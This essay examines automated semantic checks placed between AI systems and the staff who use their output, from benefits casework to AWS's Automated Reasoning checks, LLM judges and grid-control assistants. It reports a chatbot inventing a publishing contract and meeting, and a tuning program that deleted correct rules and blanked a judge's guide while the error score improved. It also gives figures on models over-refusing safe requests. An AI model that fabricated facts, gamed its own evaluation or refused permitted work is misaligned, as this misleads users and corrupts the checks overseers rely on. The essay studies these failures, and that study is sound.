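# Checks on what AI outputs mean, and control over the people who use them

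## What is being checked, and whose judgement is at stake

A semantic check is an automated test of whether the content of an AI system's output is true, permitted or consistent with stated rules. An organisation that uses AI to support decisions can place such a check between the AI system and the staff who read its output, to catch the system's mistakes. But staff work from whatever comes through the check, so it can also determine what a caseworker, clinician or grid controller is able to conclude or do.

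In an invented case, a mother of two applies for an income-tested housing benefit, and an AI system condenses her sixty-page file to half a page. The summary says that her brother is a temporary visitor and that his wages do not count towards household income. A second program checks the summary against the agency's policy. One of the program's rules counts any adult who has slept at an address for more than ninety days as a member of the household. The brother has been there for four months, so the program marks the summary "inconsistent with policy". The caseworker, who has visited the family twice, knows that the brother still rents a flat in another town and came to look after the children during their mother's chemotherapy. The policy manual allows exceptions for temporary care, so she thinks the summary is right and the program's verdict is wrong.

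The caseworker is the operator, the person who uses the AI system's output in her work. The designer is whoever wrote the ninety-day rule into the program, whether that is a software vendor, head office or a regulator. If the verdict appears as a note in the margin and the caseworker can carry on, the agency has only a semantic check. If the payment form stays locked until someone changes the sentence about the brother or a supervisor releases the case, the check is also a gate, meaning that its verdict changes what can happen next by blocking, rewriting, delaying or escalating. The program tested one machine-written sentence, not the caseworker's judgement, but the gate prevents her from paying the family unless she changes a sentence she believes to be true or asks for permission.

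### Form, meaning and the operator's decision

Some checks cover only the form of an output, such as whether the summary has all its fields and whether the date fields contain dates. A summary can pass these checks and still be false. A check on meaning tests whether the brother really is a visitor and whether policy lets the agency disregard his wages. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026), a philosophical paper on why optimisation-based systems cannot respond to norms, treats AI outputs as statistical hypotheses, not expert testimony. It argues that every consequential output needs evaluation against the standards of its field, and that a procedural check of surface features is no substitute.

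A check can also examine the operator's own decision. The program might compare the award the caseworker enters with the award the rules predict, and flag her when the two differ. Running the ninety-day rule on the caseworker's written reasons instead of the AI system's summary requires only small technical changes beyond swapping the input text. Drift is the gradual movement of checks towards the operator's decision, so that a check introduced to test the machine comes to restrict or assess the person without anyone having decided that it should.

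Software that reads the operator's own text already exists. The Social Security Administration (2024), the US agency that decides federal disability claims, lists in its AI inventory a program named Insight, which gives adjudicators real-time alerts on the free text of disability decisions. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022), Insight extracts the findings and reasoning from a written decision, pulls the claimant's data from the case system, and applies rules and statistical models to look for roughly 30 quality issues. For example, it uses the claimant's date of birth on file to test whether an age-related regulation cited in the decision applies. Insight resembles a semantic check of AI output, except that people write the decisions it examines.

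### Why organisations want checks

Language models produce false statements that read as well as true ones. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) describes the case of a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems in his spare time. A chatbot praised the poems, told him he had a publishing contract with a 100,000-yuan advance, and directed him to a real place in his town to sign it. He prepared for the appointment, but no agent came. The chatbot had fabricated the contract and the meeting, and a test of the messages' form would not have detected this.

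Models can also be inconsistent in tasks that require consistency. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) had several language models rank homeless households in St. Louis by priority, using real intake questionnaires. The rankings differed between runs of the same model, between models, and from the official vulnerability scores. They also predicted caseworkers' actual allocations less accurately than those scores, which were not good predictors themselves. To protect confidentiality, the researchers ran this part only on models they could host locally, so the size of the problem in today's strongest systems is unknown.

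It is unsafe to assume that the operator will catch such errors, because of automation bias, people's tendency to accept machine advice. Drawing on earlier work by John Zerilli and colleagues, Ji notes that algorithmic decision support can produce over-reliance and weaker judgement even where a person keeps formal authority. A second program is a sensible answer to this, but its verdict is machine advice too, and an operator who accepts a wrong summary may accept a wrong verdict just as readily.

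There is also a need for reasons that someone else can audit. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (Goldsmith and Yang, 2025) gives the usual definition of accountability as an obligation to explain and justify one's actions to someone with the power to question and evaluate them. A check can supply part of that explanation by tying a particular sentence to a particular rule.

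Human decisions were already inconsistent before the software arrived. Glaze and colleagues cite research that found wide disparities between disability judges, apparently driven by subjective factors. The agency's appeals office found that nearly all errors were inadvertent and probably came from shortcuts. *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019), an audit by the SSA Office of the Inspector General, reports that the appeals office studied about 50,000 cases. Insight users recorded 0.9 errors per case, compared with 0.7 for non-users, and adjudicators sent back 12.6% of users' cases for quality problems, compared with 21.5% of non-users' cases. Use was voluntary, so the more careful analysts may have chosen it. The result is therefore only a promising correlation, and Glaze and colleagues call formal evaluation of Insight's effects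 limited.

### Discretion at the front line

Discretion is the range of choices an operator can make without another person's permission. The standard account of discretion in public services is Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), which studies teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public. Lipsky argued that these workers' decisions, added together, effectively become the policy that citizens receive. Police officers choose whom to arrest, and prison guards who report inmates for "silent insolence" decide what counts as a dirty look. Senior officials still set benefit levels and eligibility categories, but adding rules does not reliably reduce discretion. Welfare regulations were so voluminous, and changed so often, that workers could apply them only selectively.

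Lipsky thought discretion was hard to remove because some situations are too complicated to reduce to a programmed format, and some tasks call for a response to the human side of a case. The brother's stay is difficult for both reasons, since a ninety-day rule does not anticipate it and judging it well requires someone who has met the family. He also thought discretion had a political function. It supports workers' self-regard and encourages clients to believe that their well-being depends on the worker, which lends the welfare state legitimacy.

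Discretion can also do harm. Lipsky described workers with huge caseloads who fell back on stereotypes and favouritism, and the book's publisher, the Russell Sage Foundation, warns of routines that reroute policy and undermine evenhanded treatment. The caseworker who makes an exception for a family she has visited may refuse the same exception to a family she has not, whereas a uniform rule would at least treat the two alike. But Lipsky traced discretion more to the dilemmas of the job than to workers' own values, as Chang and Brewer (2022) point out. If he was right, a check that prevents exceptions without reducing caseloads takes away a way of coping with those dilemmas but doesn't resolve them.

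His example of the US veterans' hospitals shows how a test of meaning could limit doctors' discretion. The rules allowed these hospitals to treat outpatients only if they were awaiting admission, and doctors apparently used this exception for patients they had no plan to admit. When the system introduced lawful outpatient care, one hospital took 148 patients into the new programme within five months. Its pre-admission list fell from 122 to 73, and 51 patients moved directly from the list to the programme. A check on form would have passed the old records, since the category existed and the doctors had filled it in. A semantic check that compared "awaiting admission" with the clinical notes might have exposed this practice, but it would also have stopped doctors treating people they judged to need care. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether one sides with the doctors or with Congress,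 which wanted strict cost accounting and no competition with private practice.

*Street Level Bureaucracy and the Corrupted World of Management* objects that Lipsky paid too little attention to managers, who have considerable discretion and shape what front-line workers can do. The objection is stronger when the rules are built into software. Goldsmith and Yang argue that AI redistributes discretion across the levels of an institution instead of simply shrinking or enlarging it. Some of that discretion moves to the people who design the systems, as Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis suggested in 2002 with their idea of "system-level" bureaucracy.

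### The right to decide and control over the decision

An operator can lose discretion without losing any right. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their economic model a principal holds the right to decide and an agent proposes a project. The principal finds out for herself which project is best with probability E, at a cost g(E) that rises ever more steeply. The agent finds out with probability e. An informed principal picks her own favourite, worth B to her. An uninformed principal accepts an informed agent's proposal, which is worth αB to her on average, where α measures how far the two parties' aims coincide (1 is full agreement). Her expected payoff is

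E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

and she does best to keep investigating until the marginal cost of looking equals the marginal gain:

g′(E) = (1 − αe)·B

The gain on the right-hand side shrinks as the agent becomes better informed. Here the caseworker is the principal, and the AI summary and its verdict are the proposal. This stretches a model of people in firms, because software has no aims, so α has to represent how well the designer's aims match hers. If α is 0.9 and the machine finds the answer half the time, the marginal gain from reading the file is 0.55B. If the machine finds the answer nine times in ten, the gain drops to 0.19B, about a third as much. A better tool thus gives her less reason to open the file, so she reads less, knows less and accepts more, even though she has the same right to decide.

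In Aghion and Tirole's model, rubber-stamping is rational because a poorly informed principal's own pick would probably be worse than the proposal. It differs from automation bias, in which people give machine advice more weight than it deserves. Training against bias would do little for a caseworker who accepts verdicts because she has eleven minutes per file. Aghion and Tirole find that overload and urgency both shift real authority towards whoever makes the proposal. They also describe superiors who deliberately let minor matters pass and step in on important ones. Such superiors are still in control, so frequent acceptance does not prove a loss of control.

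The principal in the model can always overrule, but a gate such as a locked payment form takes that power from the caseworker. She can now only propose an answer about the brother, and someone else decides, which puts her in the agent's position. The model also predicts that the more a superior interferes, the less effort an agent puts into finding things out. So the gate, too, gives her a reason to stop reading files, because what she learns may not affect the decision.

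Smaller features of a system can have similar effects. *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (2026) warns that interface choices, how confidence is framed and how well the system fits the workflow can shift the authority a clinician experiences, whatever the formal label. *Technohybridism* (2026), a theoretical paper, observes that people increasingly approve machine-generated wordings from a set that other people's choices have shaped. If the caseworker's screen offers only "household member" and "lodger", she can choose between them but cannot record a man who came for the chemotherapy.

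### What counts as drift

The rules on using Insight show the boundary between open control and drift. The appeals office left its use voluntary. The hearings office, whose staff draft decisions for judges, required its writers to use Insight for fully favourable decisions and planned to extend the requirement to unfavourable ones. This requirement binds staff, and one may think it a bad rule, but it is not drift, because management adopted it openly, auditors examined it, and writers who disliked it knew what to object to.

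From April 2018 the hearings office could report Insight use by individual user, which had previously meant searching server logs by hand. Counting use is not in itself staff appraisal, but it would start to become so if team leaders used the figures in annual reviews simply because they were available. Glaze and colleagues suggest that managers could promise in advance not to use such data for performance evaluation, so that any change would require someone to break that promise.

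The SSA Office of the Inspector General found that the agency's disability policy office had never reviewed the content of the flags, although experts in the appeals office had assembled and validated the policy links behind them. One user reported that the software flagged a decision that complied with the appeals office's own feedback. Management required writers to use the software, but the policy office had not determined that its flags stated policy correctly. If writers had begun to redraft decisions just to clear the flags, the flags would have become policy without that office's approval, even though everyone knew about the requirement to use the software. The agency agreed to a policy review.

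A manager who buys a check to watch staff, but tells them it is there for the AI, has made a decision and hidden it, so this is not drift either. Ji takes from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit a contrast between opting, in which a person confronts a consequential change as her own, and drifting, in which she enters it through inertia or procedural momentum. Ji adds that a life someone drifted into may turn out well. An agency that drifts might likewise end up making fairer awards, but nobody would have had to justify the change, and staff would have no decision they could contest.

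### What researchers have studied

Direct studies of how semantic checks on AI output affect operators appear to be scarce. Most of the evidence comes from drug alerts, risk scores and workflow software, and each differs from the caseworker's situation. A drug alert tests a clinician's order, while a risk score is advice that no second system checks. In an experiment by Amanda Kube and colleagues, described by Pokharel and colleagues, 458 online participants decided which of two homeless households should get intensive housing support. Seeing risk scores nudged undecided participants towards households with a lower risk of returning to homelessness, and strengthened the leanings of those who already had a style of choosing. This is fair evidence that machine output can shift people's judgement even when they keep the right to decide, but the participants were not caseworkers and the experiment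 did not test a gate.

Records from real workplaces are hard to interpret for another reason. Aghion and Tirole caution against measuring authority by counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, because subordinates who expect to be overruled do not make proposals. A low count of overrides at a gate is ambiguous in the same way, since the verdicts may be right or the caseworkers may have given up. Goldsmith and Yang cite a Dutch study of subsidy allocation in which computerised monitoring recorded social workers' decisions but not how much discretion they had exercised. An agency could have a complete log of the brother's case and still not know whether the caseworker agreed with the outcome.

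## How a semantic check turns text into a verdict

To test the sentence about the brother against policy, a program needs both in a form it can compare. In several current systems, language models do this translation and a conventional program then applies the rules. One such system is Automated Reasoning checks, a feature of Amazon Bedrock, the platform through which Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers AI models to business customers. AWS has published enough detail to follow the process from source document to verdict.

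### From a policy document to rules

The customer starts by uploading a document such as an HR handbook. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, mostly AWS staff, describes the next steps. The software splits the document into passages, and a language model picks out the statements that logic can express and writes variables and rules for them. Different passages may produce different names for the same idea, so the software groups similar variables and merges each group. "Months of service" and "tenure in months" might become one variable, which is a mistake if the handbook gives them different meanings.

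A variable can hold a true-or-false value, a number or one item from a fixed list, but not free text. Most rules have an if-then form. The main example in AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, a reference page for customers, concerns parental leave:

`(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)`

In English, the rule is that if an employee is full-time and has worked for more than twelve months, they are eligible for parental leave. Each variable also has a plain-language description, which AWS calls the most important factor in translating text correctly. If the description of `tenureMonths` is only "How long the employee has worked", a model may not convert "2 years" to 24.

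AWS then generates a fidelity report, which compares the rules with the uploaded document. A coverage score from 0 to 1 measures how much of the document the rules represent, and an accuracy score on the same scale measures how closely they match it. The report links each rule to numbered statements in the document, so an HR specialist who can't read formal logic can still review the rules. Both scores compare the rules only with the uploaded document, so if the housing agency's exception for temporary care is in a circular that nobody uploaded, the rules can omit it and still score perfectly.

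Customers can also write test questions with expected verdicts, or review scenarios that the software generates from the rules and mark which ones should be possible. An and colleagues describe this vetting stage as optional. They consider careful reading of every rule a strong safeguard, but acknowledge that it becomes difficult when many complex rules interact.

### From an answer to a verdict

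In AWS's example, an employee tells a chatbot that she works full-time and has been with the company for 18 months, and asks whether she can take parental leave. The chatbot answers that she is eligible. Several language models independently translate this exchange into premises (the facts of the case) and claims (the statements to test). Here the premises are `isFullTime = true` and `tenureMonths = 18`, and the claim is `eligibleForParentalLeave = true`.

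The software then compares the logical meaning of the translations, so two can agree even if the models wrote them differently. The share that agree is the confidence score, and the customer sets the minimum score a translation needs. By default, An and colleagues require all three to agree.

A translation that passes this threshold goes to a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true together. The solver searches for a situation in which the policy's rules and the premises hold but the claim is false. A full-time employee with 18 months' service satisfies both conditions of the rule, so no such situation exists and the verdict is VALID.

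The table applies the same rule to each of the main verdicts. The cases for INVALID, SATISFIABLE and TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS are extensions of AWS's example.

| Verdict | Condition | Example | What AWS recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALID | M and P ⊨ C | Full-time, 18 months; the answer is "eligible" | Show the answer and log the supporting rules |
| INVALID | M and P ⊨ ¬C | Full-time, 18 months; the answer is "not eligible" | Rewrite or block the answer |
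| SATISFIABLE | Neither C nor ¬C follows | Part-time, 18 months; the answer is "not eligible" | Add the missing conditions, ask the user or attach a caveat |
| IMPOSSIBLE | M ⊨ ¬P | The employee is "full-time and also part-time" | Look for a contradiction in the input or the rules |
| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | Agreement is below the threshold | One model turns "2 years" into 24 months, another into 2 | Improve the descriptions, ask the user or adjust the threshold |

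In the part-time case, the solver can neither prove nor disprove the refusal, because the rule grants leave to full-time staff and leaves everyone else's position open. This may look odd, since many readers would take the rule to exclude part-time staff. If that is the intended meaning, the extracted rule is missing the word "only", and every refusal to a part-timer will come back as SATISFIABLE.

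When an answer contains several claims, the overall result is the worst individual verdict. From worst to best, AWS ranks the verdicts TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS, IMPOSSIBLE, INVALID, SATISFIABLE and VALID. One ambiguous sentence can therefore make the overall result TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS, even if every other claim is VALID.

The solver is most useful when conditions interact. An and colleagues give the example of a park with a low-season price, a senior discount, a processing fee, a tax and credits that visitors can buy below face value. A senior with $35.40 asks a chatbot whether she can get in, and it says she can't. Without credits she would need $35.75, but buying $15 of credit for $9 lowers the total to about $35.34. The check returned SATISFIABLE and produced a scenario in which she gets in. Two Claude models asked to judge the same answer accepted it as valid.

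According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the service returns findings but doesn't block answers itself. The customer's application determines what happens to an answer, including whether to block it. In an outage-management system that AWS developed with the consultancy PwC, the software uses INVALID and SATISFIABLE verdicts to rewrite or extend the AI system's answers. A control-room engineer can't know what the first answer was unless such a system also displays it.

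### What VALID leaves out

Suppose the employee adds that she has resigned and will leave next week. None of the three variables in the example policy can represent a resignation. The models still translate "full-time" and "18 months", the rule still applies, and the verdict is still VALID.

AWS acknowledges this limit, giving the example of a student who plans to hand in homework late with a fake doctor's note. If no variable records whether a note is fake, the check may find the plan valid. The service should list the fake note as an untranslated premise, and AWS advises customers to treat such text as a warning. The same applies to claims. If the chatbot had promised leave "at full pay", the verdict would cover her eligibility but not her pay. But the published ranking of verdicts doesn't include untranslated text, so an application that reads only the overall result could display VALID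 without the warning.

Text that does get translated can be translated wrongly, and the solver's conclusion is reliable only if the translation is. AWS tells customers to suspect the translation first when a test fails unexpectedly. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tested a way to detect bad translations on rules from two Texas legal codes. A language model turned each rule into logic, turned the logic back into English and then translated that English into logic. A solver compared the two logical versions. Even after the study's repair procedure, rules that failed the comparison showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as rules that passed. A pass is evidence of a faithful translation but not proof, because a model can make the same mistake twice.

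Disagreement is common even between equally capable models. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) had one AI agent specify the eligibility criteria of clinical trials in formal logic and another implement them. When the same model filled both roles, the two agents disagreed on about 40.7% of the documents evaluated for meaning. The figure doesn't apply directly to AWS's service, which translates short answers into an existing list of variables, but eligibility criteria are similar to the text a benefits agency would need to formalise.

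Some sentences also have more than one legitimate reading. *FOL-Proof* (2026) presents a translation checker that certifies a translation if it matches any admissible reading of the sentence, and abstains if the test is inconclusive. AWS's service instead checks whether models agree, and reports ambiguity when they don't agree enough. If a policy manual can reasonably be read two ways, FOL-Proof's checker allows either reading, while AWS's service may send the case back until someone rewrites the description so that the models' readings all match.

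### What "99%" measures

AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) announced the service's general release. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026) changes the accuracy claim to "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". Both are the vendor's own claims, and readers could easily take the second to mean that the service recognises 99% of correct answers.

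The measurements by An and colleagues don't support that impression. Their main measure is soundness, the share of all decisions in which the check did not declare a wrong answer VALID. On a benchmark of questions about policy conditions, the service scored 99.4%, because it approved only 10 wrong answers in 1,689 decisions. But a check that never approved anything would score 100%. The service confirmed 169 of the 1,131 valid answers, or 14.9%.

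The table compares this result with those from a version that used only one translation and from judges, language models that receive the policy and the answer and give a verdict directly.

| Method | Valid answers confirmed (of 1,131) | Wrong answers confirmed (of 558) |
|---|---|---|
| AWS's check, three translations must agree | 169 | 10 |
| AWS's check, one translation | 317 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 400 | 35 |
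| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 622 | 49 |

Requiring three matching translations prevented 17 wrong approvals but lost 148 correct ones. The researchers chose this trade deliberately because they designed the service for regulated industries, where a wrong approval can do serious harm. Confirming valid answers was a secondary goal. Whether the trade suits a benefits office depends on what happens to the 962 valid answers that the check didn't confirm. If the caseworker can read and use them anyway, she loses little, but if the payment form stays locked, most of the correct answers create extra work or delay. Newer models have since replaced the one used as a judge, so the gap between the methods may have changed.

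### Judges, and separating reading from rules

A model judge doesn't need a list of variables because it reads the whole text, so it can take the resignation or the chemotherapy into account. According to *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), solvers give rigorous but partial feedback, while model-based checks can cover the full meaning but offer no formal guarantee and depend heavily on the model's ability.

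The verdict also depends on which model does the judging. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a checker that uses program code for requirements such as "contains this keyword" and a model judge for requirements such as tone. They point out that the judge's verdicts hold only relative to the model and its settings. If the checker repeatedly fails to write working code for a mechanical requirement, it falls back on the judge's subjective verdict, even though the requirement should have had an objective test.

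*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running judges for contract analysis, compliance review and code assessment. The judges tended to rate code too highly when it looked tidy but contained serious defects. Other failures came from the surrounding software. In one case, a data-loading error reversed some of the human decisions used as the correct answers, and a program tuning the system's instructions deleted correct compliance rules to match the reversed decisions. In another, the tuning program replaced a judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge stopped producing ratings and the software filled in a default score of 3, but the measured error improved from 0.96 to 0.92 even though the judge was no longer working. This is one engineer's field report, with small test sets and single runs.

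Wahi concludes that a judge should only advise, and that a mechanical rejection should always override a judge's approval. That makes sense for stopping a tuning program from corrupting its own instructions. It would work badly in the housing case, where the mechanical test is the ninety-day rule, because the judge could not release the payment even if it correctly identified why the brother was there.

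*PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that interprets a text and applies rules in separate steps. A language model estimates the probability that each statement on a list is true, for example that a request is harmful or that a response refuses it. A logic program then combines these probabilities according to written rules. If any rule against unsafe help scores above 0.5, the system recommends a refusal or a rewrite. If none does, but a rule against unnecessary refusal scores above 0.5, it recommends a helpful answer.

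The researchers tested it on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests. Many of the safe requests contain alarming words. All four methods used the same underlying model, and a different model scored the final answers.

| Method | Safe requests refused or unnecessarily limited | Unsafe requests given harmful help |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.0% | 22.0% |
| Policy added to the prompt | 33.2% | 0.0% |
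| Model judge | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| PL-Guard | 14.4% | 0.5% |

PL-Guard gave harmful help on 1 request and refused 36 safe ones, while the judge's version gave harmful help on 12 and refused 13 safe ones. Chatterji and colleagues regard unsafe help as the more serious error, which is reasonable for a public chatbot. In a clinic, however, a refused request may be a doctor's question about a dangerous dose, so the same trade-off could be a bad one. The scores also depend on the scoring method. A simple search for refusal phrases put PL-Guard's over-refusal rate at 34.0%.

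The separation makes it possible to find where a verdict went wrong. When a user asked how to blow up a balloon, the base model refused. PL-Guard gave a probability of 0.867 that the response was a refusal and 0.621 that the context was harmless. Multiplying them gives about 0.54, just above the threshold, so the system recommended a helpful answer. With a threshold of 0.55, the refusal would have stood.

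In another case, a user asked how to get someone else's official record. The model put the probability that the request was harmful at only 0.060, so the rules left the original answer alone. The rules worked correctly on the facts they received, but the list of facts had no entry for third-party records or for authorisation. The researchers suggest adding these, though they note that the answer, which directed the user to the proper government office, was arguably safe. Expanding the list from 4 facts to 16 reduced both kinds of error, but expanding it from 16 to 24 changed neither.

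### True conclusions that mislead

Even a correct translation and a correct proof can leave the reader with a false belief. *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which it is established that tariffs for France will go up 10%. It follows logically that tariffs for "either France or some other European countries" will go up 10%, because an "or" statement is true whenever one of its parts is. But people who read the second sentence usually conclude that other countries may face higher tariffs, which the original fact doesn't support.

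Conditional sentences have a similar effect, because people often read "if" as "only if". In the leave example, a chatbot could correctly state that employees are eligible if they work full-time and have more than twelve months' service, and the check would return VALID. A manager could then turn away a part-time employee, although the rule doesn't determine whether she is eligible. The check would have returned SATISFIABLE for the statement that she is ineligible.

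Chan and colleagues argue that showing people the logical steps and letting them judge isn't enough, because many users won't inspect the steps, and the steps may not reveal what a reader will infer from the wording. They propose having a language model list the conclusions readers are likely to draw, then checking each of those too. They acknowledge that the model could invent irrelevant conclusions or introduce social biases. Their position paper draws on earlier research in linguistics and cognitive science, so it doesn't establish how often a caseworker or clinician would be misled, but it does give a good reason not to treat VALID as "safe to act on".

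### Computed values beside model commentary

A design for electricity control rooms avoids part of this problem by keeping computed values separate from the model's prose. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, built an assistant for a simulation of the Greek transmission network. The operator asks a question in ordinary language, the language model chooses an analysis tool and its settings, and conventional software does the calculations. In place of each computed number, the model inserts a reference such as F1, which a control layer replaces with the stored value.

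Each answer ends with a block of results that gives every value with its variable, unit and time, followed by a line naming the tool and settings that produced them. The commentary around the values is still written by the model. If the model types a number directly or uses an unknown reference, the control layer withholds the answer and shows a standard summary of the results instead. This happened in 4 of 331 answers in the main test. In all 331, the numbers the operator received could be traced to the software's results or the request's settings. In a separate comparison without the control layer, the numbers could be traced this way in only 39.2% of answers.

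A traceable number can still answer a different question from the one the operator asked. In 11 of 310 runs, the model chose the wrong data source or settings, for example by retrieving solar output when the operator had asked for wind. The values passed the check because they were genuine results. An operator could notice the mistake from the variable label and the source line, which is an advantage over a bare verdict, but nobody has yet tested whether operators do. Mylonas and colleagues plan a control-room study to test this.

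The layer also wrongly rejects answers. In a further test of 132 runs, it withheld two answers, one of which contained a correct copy of a computed value. Another rule replaces the answer with an error message when fewer than half of the expected measurements are available, so an engineer who would accept a rough estimate from 45% of the data can't get one from the assistant.

### Why most rejections can be wrong

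A check that is usually right can still be wrong in most of its rejections. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. The check catches 90% of the wrong outputs and falsely rejects 10% of the acceptable ones. It therefore rejects 45 wrong outputs and 95 acceptable ones, so 68% of its 140 rejections are false.

The reason is that acceptable outputs are so much more numerous that a small error rate among them outweighs a high success rate among the wrong ones. If b is the share of outputs that are wrong, d the share of those that the check catches and f the share of acceptable outputs that it rejects, then

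share of rejections that are false = f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + d·b]

With the same check and a worse AI system that gets 200 of the 1,000 outputs wrong, the share of rejections that are mistaken falls to 31%. With a better system that gets only 10 wrong, it rises to 92%. If an agency upgrades its AI system but leaves the check unchanged, a larger share of rejections will therefore be mistaken, and staff who see many false alarms may stop taking rejections seriously.

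A soundness score wouldn't show any of this. The check in the illustration approves 5 wrong outputs in 1,000 decisions, so its soundness is 99.5% by An and colleagues' definition. Their benchmark has a similar pattern. An application that blocked every answer not marked VALID would have blocked 1,510 answers, of which 962 (64%) were valid.

### Settings that decide what an operator may conclude

In the caseworker's problem, the ninety-day rule is part of the policy (M), the brother's four-month stay is the premise (P), and the summary's statement that he isn't a household member is the claim (C). The solver correctly returns INVALID. The caseworker disagrees because of the flat in another town and the chemotherapy, but these reasons appear at most as untranslated text.

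Her conclusion becomes possible only if the designer adds a variable for temporary carers and exempts them from the rule. Even then, the verdict changes only to SATISFIABLE, because the amended rule no longer makes the brother a household member but doesn't establish that he isn't one. To get VALID, the designer would also need to add a rule that temporary carers are not members.

How the application handles SATISFIABLE therefore has a large effect on the caseworker's discretion, because that result covers the cases the rules leave open. If the payment form unlocks only for VALID, she needs permission for anything the rules don't establish, whereas if it locks only for INVALID, she can use her own judgement in the open cases. This choice may be a single line in the application's code and can look like an ordinary technical default.

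The agreement threshold works in a similar way. AWS presents it as a balance between coverage and accuracy. A high setting reduces wrong approvals but also holds back more text that the models interpret differently, and unusual family circumstances probably produce more of that text than routine ones. If so, the check is strictest on the files where a caseworker's knowledge matters most. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026), which describes a check on software that operates computers, reduces the trade-off between wrong blocks and wrong passes to one number. The researchers set that number from test cases. The application determines what happens after a block, including whether a person sees it.

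Corrections also have to be deployed before they take effect. AWS lets customers edit a draft of their rules while the live system uses a numbered version that can't change. This protects staff from rules that shift without notice, but even after an administrator accepts the caseworker's objection and corrects the draft, the live check will keep returning INVALID for the brother until someone deploys a new version.

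## Who defines the categories and rules

The caseworker can't add a category for temporary carers herself. Somebody else has to agree that it is needed, define it and deploy it. Researchers argued over this arrangement in the early 1990s in connection with an office message system without AI.

### Requests and promises

The system was The Coordinator. Flores, Graves and colleagues (1988), a group that included its designers, reported that it was in widespread commercial use on personal computers. Its designers based it on a theory of language as social action, in which people speak to do things, such as ask or promise. A sender chose the kind of act from a short menu, typed the message, and entered how it related in time to earlier and expected messages. The program tracked the commitments people made and warned when one might fail. An article in Communications of the ACM describes the basic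 pattern as a loop in which one person makes a request and another agrees to and fulfils it.

The designers did not expect a computer to work out what a message meant, so they had senders label their own messages. In the checks that AWS sells, language models apply the labels, and the person whose words they label may never see the result. In both cases, the designer supplies the list of possible labels.

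Suchman (1993), an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, objected to the scheme. In *Do Categories Have Politics?*, she argued that such labels carry an agenda of discipline and control over the people who have to use them. She drew on studies of recorded talk, which show that listeners' responses help to shape what a speaker means, so an intention isn't always settled when a message is sent. "Could you look at this by Friday?" may turn out to be a request, or only a way of finding out whether a colleague is busy, depending on the reply. Someone who must choose "request" before sending has to restate her action in the software's vocabulary, and she leaves a record that others can later use to call her to account.

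The designers presented this as self-improvement. They thought people were mostly unaware of the commitments they made at work and would communicate better once they learned to notice them. Suchman saw outsiders deciding that the way other people talked was defective and prescribing a remedy. She borrowed an example from the sociologist Harvey Sacks, who had studied teenagers and their cars. Adults categorized these young people as "teenagers", but they called themselves "hotrodders", a category whose membership and standards they could enforce on each other. Suchman considered refusing an imposed category or inventing another a form of resistance, because whoever controls a category also controls how others assess the people in it.

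Suchman also found a tension in the designers' account. They offered The Coordinator as a cure for a panicked, confused atmosphere, yet reported that it worked best where people were already confident about their position and power. She concluded that the software mainly reproduced an existing order.

### The grandfather's pocket

Terry Winograd, who had developed the approach with Fernando Flores, replied with a story about his grandfather's small business. His grandfather took money out of his pocket when he bought something and put money in when he sold something. This worked with one or two employees, but as the business grew he needed records of what had come in and gone out, partly for himself and partly for the tax authorities. In *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, Winograd (1994) argued that growing organisations need records of promises and requests for similar reasons.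 An organisation with 10,000 employees and thousands of suppliers can't rely on people remembering who agreed to what. And if every office invented its own accounting procedures, nobody could match one set of accounts against another.

On this view, shared categories allow kinds of cooperation that would otherwise be impossible. Winograd thought the question was how to impose standard structures appropriately, not whether to impose them. He also denied that a formal description drives out others. A notation for dance steps doesn't stop anyone from discussing a dance in other terms.

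The analogy fits part of what a benefits agency does, since two offices need the same definition of income if a family moves between them. But deciding whether the brother belongs to the household is less like counting money than like classifying a repair as an expense or an investment, which two competent accountants may do differently. Accountants can record either classification in a ledger, but a locked payment form allows only one answer about the brother.

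Winograd gave another reason for fixed categories, which was that people only knew how to build programs that worked with them. Language models have weakened that argument, since a model judge can read a paragraph about the chemotherapy. But a solver still needs its variables, and the power to define categories moves to whoever writes the judge's instructions.

His reply was also more conciliatory than the analogy suggests. He accepted three of Suchman's observations after separating them from what he called the drama of oppressor and oppressed.

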